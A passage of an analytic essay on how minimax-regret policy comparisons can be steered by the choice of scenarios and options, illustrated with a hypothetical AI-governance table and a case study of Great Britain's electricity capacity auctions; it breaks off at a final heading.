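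Later theorists asked which principles a person would have to accept in order to choose by minimax regret. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several such accounts into one framework. He replaces full independence with two weaker conditions, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* paraphrases. The first applies when there is no uncertainty because each option has the same outcome in every scenario. Adding an option then can't change the decision unless the chooser selects the new option. The second sets the same limit under uncertainty, but only for a new option that is not strictly the best in any scenario. Neither condition covers Halt, so adding it may change the decision under minimax regret even if the chooser doesn't select it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still includes the second condition among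 its axioms for a version of minimax regret.

Stoye also treats violations of independence, where someone's choices shift with the menu, as a sign of *ambiguity*, meaning that the person has no settled probabilities. This fits the proof above, where a regret minimiser whose choices never shift turns out to be acting on probabilities. But it doesn't show that people who choose this way choose well. A government might be right to say it doesn't know the odds and still not want the presence of Halt on the menu to determine its choice between Gated and Pause.

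### Is this a flaw?

Zachary calls menu dependence a "dubious property" and says that the preference between two decisions depends "somewhat illogically" on the rest of the set. The Halt example supports him. Pause beats Gated by 50 points in Severe and loses to it by 15 in Rivalry, with or without Halt. A minister who switched from Gated to Pause after hearing about a policy worse than both would find it awkward to explain the change to a parliament, because the consequences of Gated and Pause would be the same as before.

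Defenders of the rule reply that what a government gave up depends on what it could have done. If Severe happens, Gated scores 70 points below the best available policy when the government could have withdrawn existing systems, and 50 points below when it could only have paused. They argue that anyone who accepts regret as the right measure of a bad decision should expect it to change when new options are added.

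The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally, in 1993, that a principle like independence can't by itself be the test of a good decision rule, because context matters. In his example, a polite person won't take the last apple from a basket but will happily take one if there are others. The apple left behind affects the choice because it changes what taking the other one means. It's harder to find a similar effect in the AI table. The payoffs of Gated and Pause already include whatever the government cares about, and they are the same whether or not Halt is on the list. If the possibility of Halt changed how rivals or companies behaved under Gated, the analyst should change Gated's payoffs, and every rule would then use the new payoffs.

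Manski argues that a violation matters only if it makes people worse off. When a single option minimizes maximum regret, that option is never dominated. He still centers his work on the rule, as *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (Manski 2025) shows. The claim about dominance is true, but avoiding dominance is a weak test here. Accelerate, Gated and Pause each win on one of the menus above, and none of the three is dominated on any of those menus. All three contradictory verdicts therefore pass Manski's test, so it can't protect a government from someone who edits the menu to get one of them.

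The reply about missed opportunities is the best of these, but it only justifies letting the verdict depend on the options a government really has, which may differ from the options listed. Suppose the government could pause, but an adviser leaves Pause off the list. The table then gives Accelerate a regret of 30 in Severe, but if Severe happens, the government will have done 80 points worse than it could have. If a pause is impossible, 30 is the correct figure and listing Pause would be a mistake. The right list therefore depends on what is possible, and a rule that depends on the list does no harm if everyone agrees about that. For AI, though, people disagree about whether anyone could enforce a pause, so advocates can influence the list of options just as they can influence the payoffs.

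### Rules that measure from somewhere else

One response is to measure regret against a less extreme standard than the best option. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* suggests using the median payoff in each scenario, so that one option with a very high payoff can't shift the standard very far. The theorem about designed options doesn't hold under this rule, and the paper says that planners who worry about gaming could consider it as an alternative.

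Using median regret doesn't stop the winner in the AI table from changing with the list of options. With the three original policies, Gated is the median in every scenario and wins with a largest median regret of zero. Removing Pause makes Accelerate the winner, 15 to 25, and adding Halt to the original three makes Pause the winner, also 15 to 25. The median does limit the effect of an extreme payoff, since raising Halt's payoff in Severe from 100 to 1,000 would not change the median.

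The rule in *Maximin Safety* measures how far each option stays above the worst one in each scenario, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. Adding an option changes these margins only if it does strictly worse than all the others in some scenario, so a weak policy that has no effect on minimax regret can change the verdict. With the three original policies, the rule picks Gated, whose smallest margin is 10. Adding Halt, which is the worst option in Easy, Modest and Rivalry, switches the verdict to Pause, by 20 to 15.

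### Changing the menu without adding or removing a policy

An adviser who can't get a policy onto or off the list may be able to change how the list describes it.

*Splitting an option* means replacing one policy with two versions of it. Suppose the analyst replaces Pause with a brief pause, with payoffs of 50, 45, 80, 60 and 35, and a long one, with payoffs of 30, 35, 80, 100 and 15. The two average out to Pause's original payoffs in every scenario, so the split adds no new assumption about whether pausing works. But the long pause raises the best payoff in Severe to 100, which raises Gated's largest regret to 70. The brief pause then wins with a largest regret of 55, while the long pause's is 75. If the brief pause alone had replaced Pause, Gated would have won with 50. Splitting a policy into two identical copies doesn't change the verdict.

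*Bundling* means joining two measures so that the government must accept or reject them together. Suppose the only version of Gated on offer also requires companies to publish every model that passes the tests. If this lets the rival catch up and cuts Gated's payoff in Rivalry from 40 to 20, Gated's largest regret becomes 70 and Pause wins.

Comparing two measures in one table can also give a different answer from deciding them separately, even if neither affects the other. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives an example with two identical projects. In one scenario, each project causes a loss of 3 if it goes ahead and none if it doesn't. In the other, each causes a loss of 4 if it doesn't go ahead and none if it does. When each project is considered alone, the largest regret is 3 for going ahead and 4 for not going ahead, so minimax regret approves both. In a joint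 table, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing one, so the rule approves only one. Someone who wants both would do better with separate decisions. Maximin can also give different answers for joint and separate decisions, but an average with fixed odds gives the same answer either way.

A rejected project can also affect which others are chosen. In another of the paper's examples, the rule picks only project Y when X, Y and Z are all available, but picks both X and Y when Z is not. The firm behind X would gain if Z dropped out, although Z would not be built in either case. The paper raises this because planners do choose projects this way. Britain's grid operator, for example, has used least worst regret in its yearly selection of network upgrades.

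*Defining an option at its weakest* means describing a policy in the least effective form that still deserves the name. Suppose acceleration advocates persuade the analyst to treat Pause as a ban in one country, which companies evade by moving abroad, so its payoff in Severe falls from 80 to 35. Pause was already losing, but the change also cuts Accelerate's largest regret from 80 to 35, and Accelerate now beats Gated. Any payoff below 50 for Pause in Severe would put Accelerate ahead. Removing Pause from the menu would have a similar result, but a reader could notice that a pause was missing, whereas the table with the weakened version still appears to include one.

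Advocates can also *leave out a middle course* and offer only the extremes. Without Gated, Pause beats Accelerate by 65 to 80. This isn't strictly menu dependence, since Pause was already ahead of Accelerate, and every rule has to pick something else when its winner is removed. But the omission is easy to make, because a choice between stopping and not stopping sounds complete. Acceleration advocates facing that choice should ask for Gated to be put back on the list, and then for Pause to be taken off.

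## When framing is strategic, and whether it moves decisions

An adviser who leaves Pause off the government's list makes Accelerate win. The adviser may want that result or may honestly think that no government could enforce a pause, and the table is the same either way. *Strategic framing* means making a framing choice because of the verdict it will produce. A good test is whether the person would have made the same choice if it had led to the opposite verdict.

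### Honest choices that look the same

Suppose an analyst leaves out the Severe scenario because she thinks dangerous systems will arrive slowly enough for people to react, and this makes Accelerate win. If she would have left it out regardless of which policy that helped, she is only disagreeing with others about what is plausible.

An analyst may also drop scenarios to keep a briefing short. Leaving out Modest and Correctable does not change the verdict, which the analyst can check by running the full table first. Dropping Severe changes the verdict, even if the analyst only meant to save space.

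Strategic framing doesn't require a lie. Someone who believes that Accelerate scores 0 in Severe but writes 35 is lying. An adviser could instead leave out Severe and give sincere estimates for Easy, Correctable and Rivalry. Accelerate does win across those three scenarios, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

Motives are often mixed, since people find it easier to believe in futures that suit them. A group whose founders fear an AI catastrophe will tend to list catastrophes, and a company that sells AI will tend to list benefits, without anyone deciding the conclusion in advance. This can make the comparison just as one-sided as strategic framing does, though it isn't strategic framing as defined here.

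### Signs of strategic framing

Outsiders can't see an adviser's reasons, but a scenario set that changes with the audience can be a sign of strategic framing. Suppose a group shows an industry ministry Easy, Modest and Correctable, and shows a defence ministry Easy, Correctable and Rivalry. Accelerate wins both times, with a largest regret of 20. Some difference is natural because the two ministries do different jobs. But Severe is missing from both sets, and a defence ministry should care about dangerous AI systems at least as much as about a rival.

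Another sign of strategic framing is that a rival policy's strongest case is missing. A reader can check by asking supporters of each losing policy which scenario favors it most. For Pause, that is Severe, where it beats Accelerate by 80 points. An honest analyst may still reject Severe, but will usually mention it and give a reason. A reader can check the options in the same way, by asking whether the table includes the version of a pause that its supporters want.

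A set of scenarios is also suspicious if someone chose it after seeing the result. If an early draft has five scenarios and Gated wins, and the final version has three and Accelerate wins, the analyst should give readers a reason for the change that doesn't depend on which option won. There may well be one, because a surprising result often leads analysts to look harder at the scenario that caused it.

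Uneven standards are easier to spot because they appear in the text. An analyst might reject Severe as speculative because nothing like it has happened, then include a future in which a rival gains a permanent lead in AI, which hasn't happened either.

None of these signs proves intent. They also miss a careful advocate who chooses a lopsided set at the start, shows it to everyone and gives a plausible reason for each omission.

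### What political scientists know about agendas

*Agenda-setting* means influencing a decision by controlling which questions and alternatives people consider. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the classic account in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Political scientists such as Robert Dahl had measured power by who got their way in important decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this misses the power to keep an issue from reaching a decision. They described a professor who plans to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing, perhaps because he fears seeming disloyal or standing alone. Anyone who studied only the votes at that meeting would conclude that everyone was content with the policy.

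In the same way, officials might never list a pause on AI because they assume serious people don't propose one. But a pause would also be missing from the list if nobody wanted it, and critics of Bachrach and Baratz complained that researchers can't easily study decisions that never took place.

In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976), Richard McKelvey studied the power of someone who controls the order of votes. He proved that when voters care about more than one dimension and no proposal can beat every other by a majority, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other outcome. For example, suppose three committee members are dividing $100 million among their districts, and the current split is $34 million, $33 million and $33 million.

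1. The chair proposes 40, 0 and 60. The first and third members gain, so it passes.
2. The chair then proposes 99, 1 and 0. The first and second members gain, so this passes too.

After two votes, the first district has nearly everything, though a majority preferred each change. The third member voted for the first proposal and ended up with nothing. She would have voted no if she had seen the second vote coming. McKelvey's result assumes that voters don't look ahead and that one person controls the proposals.

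William Riker, in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), coined the word *heresthetic* for winning by changing the structure of a choice without changing anyone's tastes. One of his cases is Senator Warren Magnuson, who in 1970 wanted to stop the government from shipping nerve gas through the Pacific Northwest. Senators from elsewhere had little reason to care. Magnuson argued that the issue was the Senate's right to a say on treaties, which mattered to all of them, and he won. In terms of the AI table, he added a row in which the other senators had something to lose.

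Scholars dispute how often this works. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical examples of unstable majorities and argued that most don't hold up. McKelvey's theorem shows that a chair could steer a committee almost anywhere, but not that chairs usually do. A regret table is easier to steer in one respect, because the person who fills it in doesn't need to win a series of votes.

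### The argument in four premises

The claim that advocates can steer AI policy through the table depends on four premises.

1. Decision-makers compare AI policies by regret.
2. The verdict of such a comparison depends on the scenario set and the option menu.
3. Advocates influence which scenarios and options go in.
4. The people who use the comparison don't correct for that influence.

The tables in the previous two sections establish the second premise. The other three premises are claims about how people behave, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

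### Do governments compare AI policies by regret?

As of October 2026, no government or AI company appears to have published a minimax-regret table it used for a decision about AI, so no public evidence supports the first premise, taken literally. Officials could be using such tables privately, but nothing suggests they are.

Rennels and colleagues chose minimax regret partly because researchers have used it fairly widely on environmental and climate questions. AI policy has no models comparable to their climate models, so an analyst would have to invent most of the numbers.

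The closest published work on AI, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to build AI that matches humans at most tasks as a set of games and works out the players' payoffs. In a game, a rival's move may depend on one's own, whereas the AI table treats the rival's behavior as a scenario that the government can't affect. An advocate could still influence the result by choosing which game to analyze.

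*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator that limits how fast a company may advance a risky technology. People learn about the technology by using it and by waiting, and holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later. The paper proves that speed limits which adapt over time are robust to how the company learns and what it wants, so the regulator can do without some information that the company might withhold.

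Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, comes closest to a procedure that governments could use. He recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails, without first agreeing on a forecast. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, for which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

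The registry would compare crisis response plans, and Mengesha doesn't calculate regrets. But he suggests that companies resist such schemes because explicit triggers expose their trade-offs and limit their managers' freedom, while vagueness helps them bargain with regulators. The same reasons could discourage a ministry from publishing a regret table, since it would have to put numbers on a missed benefit and on a disaster.

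### Regret without a table

Policymakers do talk about regret informally. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined experts to discuss "no-regrets" actions the US government could take on AI misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The phrase usually means a step that is cheap and useful whatever happens. Collecting reports of AI accidents might be an example.

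Strictly, a no-regrets option has zero regret in every scenario, so whether an option qualifies depends on which scenarios are included. Accelerate has zero regret in Easy, Modest and Rivalry, so an advocate who lists only those three can accurately call it a no-regrets policy. Pause has zero regret in Correctable and Severe, so its supporters could do the same by listing only those two.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reason in a similar way without using the word. They argue that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open. This is closer to maximin than to minimax regret because it starts from the worst outcomes, but it still depends on which disasters planners consider.

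Omitting a scenario still has an effect despite this loss of precision, because a minister who never hears about Severe can't worry about it, whichever rule she uses. The effects of the option menu are less certain to remain. Including Halt changes the verdict only if the minister subtracts payoffs, which she doesn't do when reasoning informally.

In informal reasoning, whether extra options matter depends on how people respond to them. The formal results about menus don't settle this, but psychologists have tested it.

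### Do advocates influence the sets?

In decision theory, the decision-maker chooses the set of scenarios, as Dominitz and Manski note, but in practice ministers delegate much of this work. Foster and Lieu discussed no-regrets actions with people from research institutes and industry, who know far more about AI than most members of Congress. This isn't improper, and legislators need the help, but these experts can shape the lists of scenarios and options before anyone compares policies.

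Advocates can also add an option to public debate. In 2023 many prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". No government adopted the pause they asked for, but the idea of a pause has been part of the debate ever since.

Mengesha seems to think the danger is real. He proposes that an independent technical panel with rotating members choose the registry's scenarios, partly to keep the companies from capturing it.

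This is good evidence that advocates supply scenarios and options, but much weaker evidence that they control which ones a government uses. Officials can add a scenario or option that an adviser left out. The third premise is best supported in areas such as energy and climate, where there are records of outsiders fighting over official scenario lists.

### Do people notice what is missing?

The fourth premise has the most direct experimental evidence. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had branches for six kinds of cause, such as a flat battery, and one for "all other problems". People attributed about 8% of failures to this last branch.

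Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given these three causes a combined 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to omissions. People judged a cause more important when it was split into two branches.

A reader who sees an AI table without the Severe scenario may also barely raise their estimate of the chance that something else will happen. The analogy isn't exact, because people were judging the causes of a familiar fault, not choosing a policy. But mechanics made the same error, even though they know cars better than most officials know AI.

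Simply including a scenario can make it seem more likely, because people tend to judge an event more likely after imagining it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) summarize later work in which merely specifying a future event made people think it more likely.

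Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true, then judge how well it fits the evidence. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. A scenario exercise is such a task, since participants accept the story and work out how to respond.

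Wording can matter as well. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence but who claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when the description made it easy to imagine other people who would also match.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so describing the Severe scenario more vividly wouldn't change the calculated regrets. It could still affect the verdict, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. For a minister reasoning informally, the effect is more direct.

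*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk. They became more concerned about catastrophe but remained more worried about immediate harms, and that worry didn't fall. So a frightening scenario can gain attention without reducing concern about other risks. However, headlines are much shorter than full scenarios, and the participants weren't choosing a policy. No published experiment seems to have given officials different sets of AI scenarios and compared their decisions.

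### Do extra options change people's choices?

Psychologists have mostly studied *decoys*, which are options clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than another. For example, someone choosing between a 50% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of $33 should ignore an added 50% chance of $18, since it is plainly worse than the first gamble. But adding it may make the first gamble look better. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992), 36% of people chose an elegant pen over $6, and 46% chose it when a less attractive pen was also offered.

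In *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997), the political scientist Kaisa Herne asked participants to choose between government programs described by numbers, and found that decoys could reverse their preferences. But the programs were highly simplified, and the choices had no consequences. Herne (1999) found that the effect persisted in gambles for real money.

Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, ran a stricter test with larger payments and 14 sets of gambles. He found the attraction effect again, at roughly half the size earlier studies reported. When the extra option was worse than both others and differed widely from them on one feature, the effect reversed. Castillo concludes that people give more weight to a feature when the options differ more on it. An adviser could use this to draw attention to the feature on which a favored policy does best.

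Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubt that decoys matter much outside the laboratory. They argue that the effect may be confined to choices in which numbers describe every feature, and that it usually disappears when people see or taste the products. This is less reassuring for policy than for shopping, because a payoff table also presents options as numbers. Ministers who read only a prose briefing would probably be less susceptible.

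Decoys may sway people who read the table without doing the arithmetic, but they don't affect the regret calculation. So an adviser who wanted to influence both those readers and the ones who calculate regret would do better to add an extreme option than a weak one.

*Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, a forum post, describes why extreme options might sway informal readers. Radical activists can make a moderate version of their position seem reasonable. The post suggests that inventing a new middle position can also make an opponent's position look radical. Survey experiments in the United States support the first effect. When voters heard about an extreme proposal, they saw the moderate policy on the same side as more central, and support for it increased.

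Including Halt among the options could therefore increase support for Pause by making it look moderate, even among people who never calculate a regret. The survey effect depends on people placing policies on a familiar political scale, which may not exist yet for AI.

### When opponents correct the table

Most of these experiments showed people only one version of a list. In politics, an opponent usually has a reason to point out what is missing. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) shows that even a naive decision-maker can reach the choice that full information would support, provided that the advocates know the relevant facts and can prove them, and that at least one of them would gain by moving the decision there.

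The last condition probably holds for the AI table. If acceleration advocates make Accelerate win by omitting Severe, restriction advocates should want to restore Severe, since they presumably prefer Gated to Accelerate. If restriction advocates make Pause win by omitting Easy and Rivalry, acceleration advocates should want to restore those scenarios. Either correction would make Gated the winner again.

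Some evidence suggests that hearing both sides helps. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that people who heard opposing arguments together were more likely to choose the side that matched their own principles than people who heard only one. The fault-tree result gives another reason to expect this, because subjects overlooked causes that they readily considered when someone listed them.

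The condition that opponents can prove their claims is harder to meet. They can prove that a published figure is wrong, but nobody can prove that the Severe scenario is plausible enough to include. Acceleration advocates can answer that it is far-fetched, and the government still has to decide whom to believe. Companies also hold much of the evidence about what their systems can do, so outside critics may not be able to support the scenarios they want to add.

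Both sides may also overlook the same scenario. If they all believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, nobody will propose a future in which progress stalls. Opponents also can't correct a list they haven't seen. If a ministry draws up its options in private, restriction advocates may not learn that Pause was never on the list until the government has announced its decision.

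## A regret rule in public use: buying electricity capacity in Great Britain

Since 2014 the government has used minimax regret, under the name least worst regret, to help decide how much electricity capacity to pay for in Great Britain. Critics can see the calculation, and an independent panel publishes a review of its inputs every year, so the case offers a rare chance to check whether the people who fill in a regret table influence the result.

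### What the government buys

Electricity demand peaks on cold winter evenings, and some power stations earn too little during the rest of the year to stay open for those few hours. The government therefore holds auctions in which it pays power stations and other suppliers to be available in a particular winter. It buys most of the capacity four years ahead, which leaves time to build new plants, and the rest one year ahead. The system operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance, recommends how much to buy. The energy secretary decides, and consumers pay through their bills. National Grid was the operator until 2024, when the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) took over.

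The government wants enough capacity to keep shortages to an average of three hours a year across mild and harsh winters. A shortage here means the market has failed to meet demand and the operator has to step in. Shortages last longer if the government buys too little capacity, but if it buys too much, consumers pay for plants that hardly ever run.

### How the calculation works

Zachary, whose proof that two scenarios can fix the verdict comes from a paper on this problem, sets out the costs that National Grid used in 2015. In scenario $i$, the yearly cost in pounds of buying $x$ megawatts of capacity is

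$$\text{cost}_i(x) = 17{,}000 \times U_i(x) + 49{,}000 \times x,$$

where $U_i(x)$ is the amount of demand, in megawatt-hours, that the operator would expect to leave unmet that year. Each unmet megawatt-hour counts as a loss of £17,000, and each megawatt of new capacity costs £49,000 a year. An extra megawatt saves £17,000 in every hour of shortage, so it is worth buying if shortages would otherwise last more than 49,000 / 17,000, or about 2.9, hours a year. This nearly matches the government's three-hour standard.

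Buying too little capacity usually causes more regret than buying too much, because expected shortages grow roughly exponentially as capacity falls. By Zachary's approximate formula, buying so little that the expected shortage triples from three hours to nine causes about twice as much regret as buying too much by the same number of megawatts, which would cut the shortage to one hour. When the scenarios are far apart, the rule therefore picks an amount closer to the highest need than to the lowest, even if nobody has tried to influence the table.

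National Grid built the rows of the table from its *Future Energy Scenarios*, which it developed with hundreds of people inside and outside the industry. The four scenarios it used in 2014 combined faster or slower cuts in carbon emissions with faster or slower economic growth. It then added *sensitivities*, which are copies of a scenario with one assumption changed, such as a colder winter or less reliable power stations. In the regret calculation, a sensitivity counts as much as a main scenario.

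The options were possible amounts of capacity to buy. In 2015 there were 19, each just enough to meet the three-hour standard in one of the 19 scenarios and sensitivities. The menu therefore already included each scenario's cheapest amount, or one very close to it, so adding another amount could hardly change the regrets. This mostly removes menu dependence, at least among single purchases. The main remaining ways to influence the result are the choices of scenarios and costs.

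### The dispute over interconnectors in 2014

In February 2014 the government appointed four energy specialists, the Panel of Technical Experts, to check National Grid's analysis. The panel's *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2014) explains that National Grid had run 31 cases, each with its own figure for the capacity needed, and had to choose one. The panel suggested least worst regret, a method National Grid already knew, and National Grid adopted it.

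The main dispute was about *interconnectors*, the cables that link the British grid to its neighbours. The existing cables had a nameplate capacity (the most they are designed to carry) of about 3.7 GW. New cables might raise this to 6 GW, about a tenth of peak demand, by the winter of 2018–19. In most cases, National Grid assumed that the cables would bring in no net power when Britain was short of electricity, with 0.75 GW of imports from the continent offsetting 0.75 GW of exports to Ireland.

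The Panel of Technical Experts thought National Grid should count at least 50% of the interconnectors' nameplate capacity. It relied mainly on modelling by the consultancy Pöyry, which found that the existing cables were equivalent to 2.3 GW of British power stations, or 62% of the cables' nameplate capacity, even when supplies abroad were tight. Countries can help each other because their power stations rarely break down at the same time. National Grid replied that future flows were very uncertain, but the panel said it had seen no evidence for this. National Grid also argued that counting interconnectors at zero would keep its figures consistent with later years, when interconnectors could bid in the auctions themselves. The panel answered that National Grid should subtract the expected imports from demand, as it did for plants that were not bidding.

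Three of National Grid's sensitivities assumed net imports of power, and two assumed net exports. The panel thought the export cases had little value, since the operator could stop exports before British customers lost power.

The panel also objected to treating a very cold winter as a separate scenario, because the three-hour standard already averages over cold and mild winters and weather records can be used to estimate how often a cold one occurs. It wanted National Grid to use minimax regret only for futures whose probability nobody could estimate, and suggested that the government try giving outlying cases a weight of perhaps 5%, compared with 100% for central ones.

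The panel complained that National Grid's method treated all the cases as equally probable. Minimax regret actually uses no probabilities, but this makes the complaint more serious, because one freak winter among the 31 cases could be one of the two that determine how much capacity the method recommends.

The panel altered a copy of National Grid's spreadsheet to change which cases were included and see how much the list mattered. It asked the government to take this work further. Overall, it concluded that National Grid's treatment of weather and interconnectors had "exaggerated the amount to procure".

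### Newbery and Grubb on the 53.3 GW target

On 30 June 2014 the energy secretary announced a target of 53.3 GW for the winter of 2018–19, the top of the range that National Grid had recommended. The bottom of the range reflected the panel's estimate for interconnectors, so the minister had both assumptions available and chose the more cautious one.

Newbery and Grubb (2014), in *The Final Hurdle?*, argued that the target was probably too high. David Newbery, an economist, also sat on the panel, so the paper isn't an independent opinion on interconnectors. But the paper could discuss the cost to consumers, which the panel's remit excluded.

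At £49 per kilowatt, 53.3 GW would cost consumers £2.6 billion a year. Newbery and Grubb thought that if interconnectors and other sources could supply 3 GW, existing plants might cover the remaining 50.3 GW. Keeping an existing plant open takes less money than building a new one, so the auction price might fall to about £25. Every seller receives the same price, so the bill would then be just under £1.3 billion. On these figures, the last 3 GW would cost about £450 per kilowatt each year, more than the purchase price of a small gas turbine. The estimate leaves out savings from lower wholesale prices. The actual auction that December cleared at £19.40, so the real bill was much smaller, though this doesn't settle whether Britain needed the extra 3 GW.

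Newbery and Grubb also disputed the most influential number in the table, the £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. It came mainly from a survey that asked people how much compensation they would want for a power cut. Households wanted about £10,000 per megawatt-hour, and small businesses nearly four times as much. The result depended on how the survey put the question. Households gave a figure only a fifth as high when asked how much they would pay to avoid a cut.

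The calculation also applied £17,000 to every hour of shortage, though few of those hours would involve power cuts. The operator would first take steps such as cutting exports, asking generators to run above their normal limits, or slightly lowering the voltage. Newbery and Grubb note that from 2016 the market would value these actions at no more than £6,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, an extra megawatt would pay for itself only if shortages otherwise lasted more than about eight hours a year, so using £6,000 in the calculation would lower the recommended capacity.

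Their last main objection was that the government could wait. A gas plant takes about two years to build, and owners of old coal stations could bring them back into use if the government guaranteed them a grid connection. Buying less in 2014 would have let ministers learn more about demand and imports before deciding on the rest. National Grid's calculation compared only single amounts bought in advance, so it left out the option of buying some now and deciding later.

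Newbery and Grubb also thought that leaving out interconnectors could be self-fulfilling. If every country ignored imports and paid for enough plants of its own, power would rarely be scarce anywhere, and new cables would earn less. Investors would then build fewer of them, making the cautious assumption about imports more accurate.

The journal version published the next year, *Security of Supply, the Role of Interconnectors and Option Values* (Newbery and Grubb, 2015), said that the amount "was excessive", where the earlier version had called it "likely to be excessive". The economics had changed little between the two versions, and the conclusion still depended on modelling of what the cables would do in a shortage.

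### A stable verdict in 2015

National Grid changed its assumption within a year. In the Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015), the same four members praise the "outstanding progress" on interconnectors, which National Grid now expected to provide several gigawatts in its central cases. The panel's criticism was probably only part of the reason. A change in the law also allowed interconnectors to bid in the auctions, so National Grid had to estimate how much each could supply.

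National Grid conceded less on the weather. It kept a sensitivity case that repeated the cold winter of 2010–11, arguing that an average of three hours of shortage a year could mean nine years with none and then one with 30 hours, which would do disproportionate harm. The Panel of Technical Experts replied that the 30 hours would probably fall on several separate evenings, that most of the shortfalls would be small, and that people would have time to prepare. It thought adding capacity for such a winter risked counting the same danger twice. National Grid tested the effect of weighting the cases, and the panel accepted that it was not material to that year's recommendation.

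Zachary reached a similar result independently. For the winter of 2019–20, National Grid compared five main scenarios, including one from the government, and 14 sensitivities. Two of the sensitivities, a low-demand version of the Slow Progression scenario and a cold-winter version of the Consumer Power scenario, determined the answer. Their regret curves cross at 47.8 GW. National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because that was the closest of the 19 amounts it was choosing from.

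Zachary then replaced minimax regret with ordinary averaging, using equal odds for different groups of scenarios.

| Method | Scenarios included | Capacity to buy (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | All 19 | 47.8 |
| Equal odds | Five main scenarios | 47.7 |
| Equal odds | Main scenarios without the government's | 48.0 |
| Equal odds | All 19 | 48.0 |
| Equal odds | All except the government's | 48.1 |

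The answers differ by at most 0.4 GW, less than 1% of the total, so no one could have got a much larger or smaller target that year by arguing for one of these sets of odds over another. The regret curves had nearly the same shape, and the scenarios were spread fairly evenly between the two extremes.

The rule was also less cautious than its reputation might suggest. Averaging over only the two decisive cases would give 47.8 GW if low demand had a 68% chance and the cold winter 32%. A planner who thought the two equally likely would buy more.

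However, Zachary varied only the odds of the cases, not which cases were included or what they assumed. One of the two decisive cases was a cold winter, the kind of case that the Panel of Technical Experts wanted to count for less. Removing it would have lowered the answer, though Zachary doesn't calculate by how much. All 19 cases also used the same £17,000 value for lost supply. The panel estimated that pricing the operator's emergency steps properly might reduce the target by 0.9 GW or more, over twice the spread in the table. It called the final recommendation "defensible" but conservative.

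### A premium on top of the rule in 2025 and 2026

Over the next decade the operator moved away from long lists of sensitivities and began to represent uncertain quantities, such as demand and the number of plants that fail to appear, as probability distributions in its central forecast. This is close to what the first panel had wanted for weather and interconnectors. But it left fewer extreme cases in the regret table, and the capacity the rule selected gave less security than ministers had accepted in earlier years.

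NESO made up the difference by adding a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the regret result, which brought the one-year-ahead target to 5.8 GW. The Panel of Technical Experts, which had four new members, supported this in its *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025). The next year NESO added 0.4 GW again, which was 8% of the one-year-ahead target of 5.0 GW. The panel's *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) supports this too, but calls it an "ad hoc adjustment".

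The Panel of Technical Experts gives two reasons: the shorter list of sensitivities made some correction necessary, and the correction kept the target in line with the level of risk that past energy secretaries had chosen. Ministers have bought enough capacity to bring expected shortages below the official three-hour standard. The panel has no authority to say how cautious the government should be, so it judges each target by its consistency with earlier ones. It also notes that three reviews of the capacity market, including the official five-year and ten-year assessments, found the approach cost-effective.

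This is a weak test if the earlier targets were too high, because staying consistent with them would repeat the mistake. The panel seems aware of the problem. In 2025 it recommended that the government reconsider the three-hour standard and the costs behind it, which were more than ten years old, and in 2026 it reported that progress was still pending. It also asked NESO and the government for a more formal way to set risk premiums.

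The premium also shows that shortening a scenario list for good technical reasons can change the result. Officials then corrected the new result towards one they already considered acceptable. NESO could probably have reached the same 5.0 GW by putting a harsher sensitivity back into the table. The whole figure would then have seemed to come from the rule, and readers would have had trouble finding the 0.4 GW. A separate premium is easier to challenge, because anyone can see its size and ask for the reason.

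### How well the independent panel works

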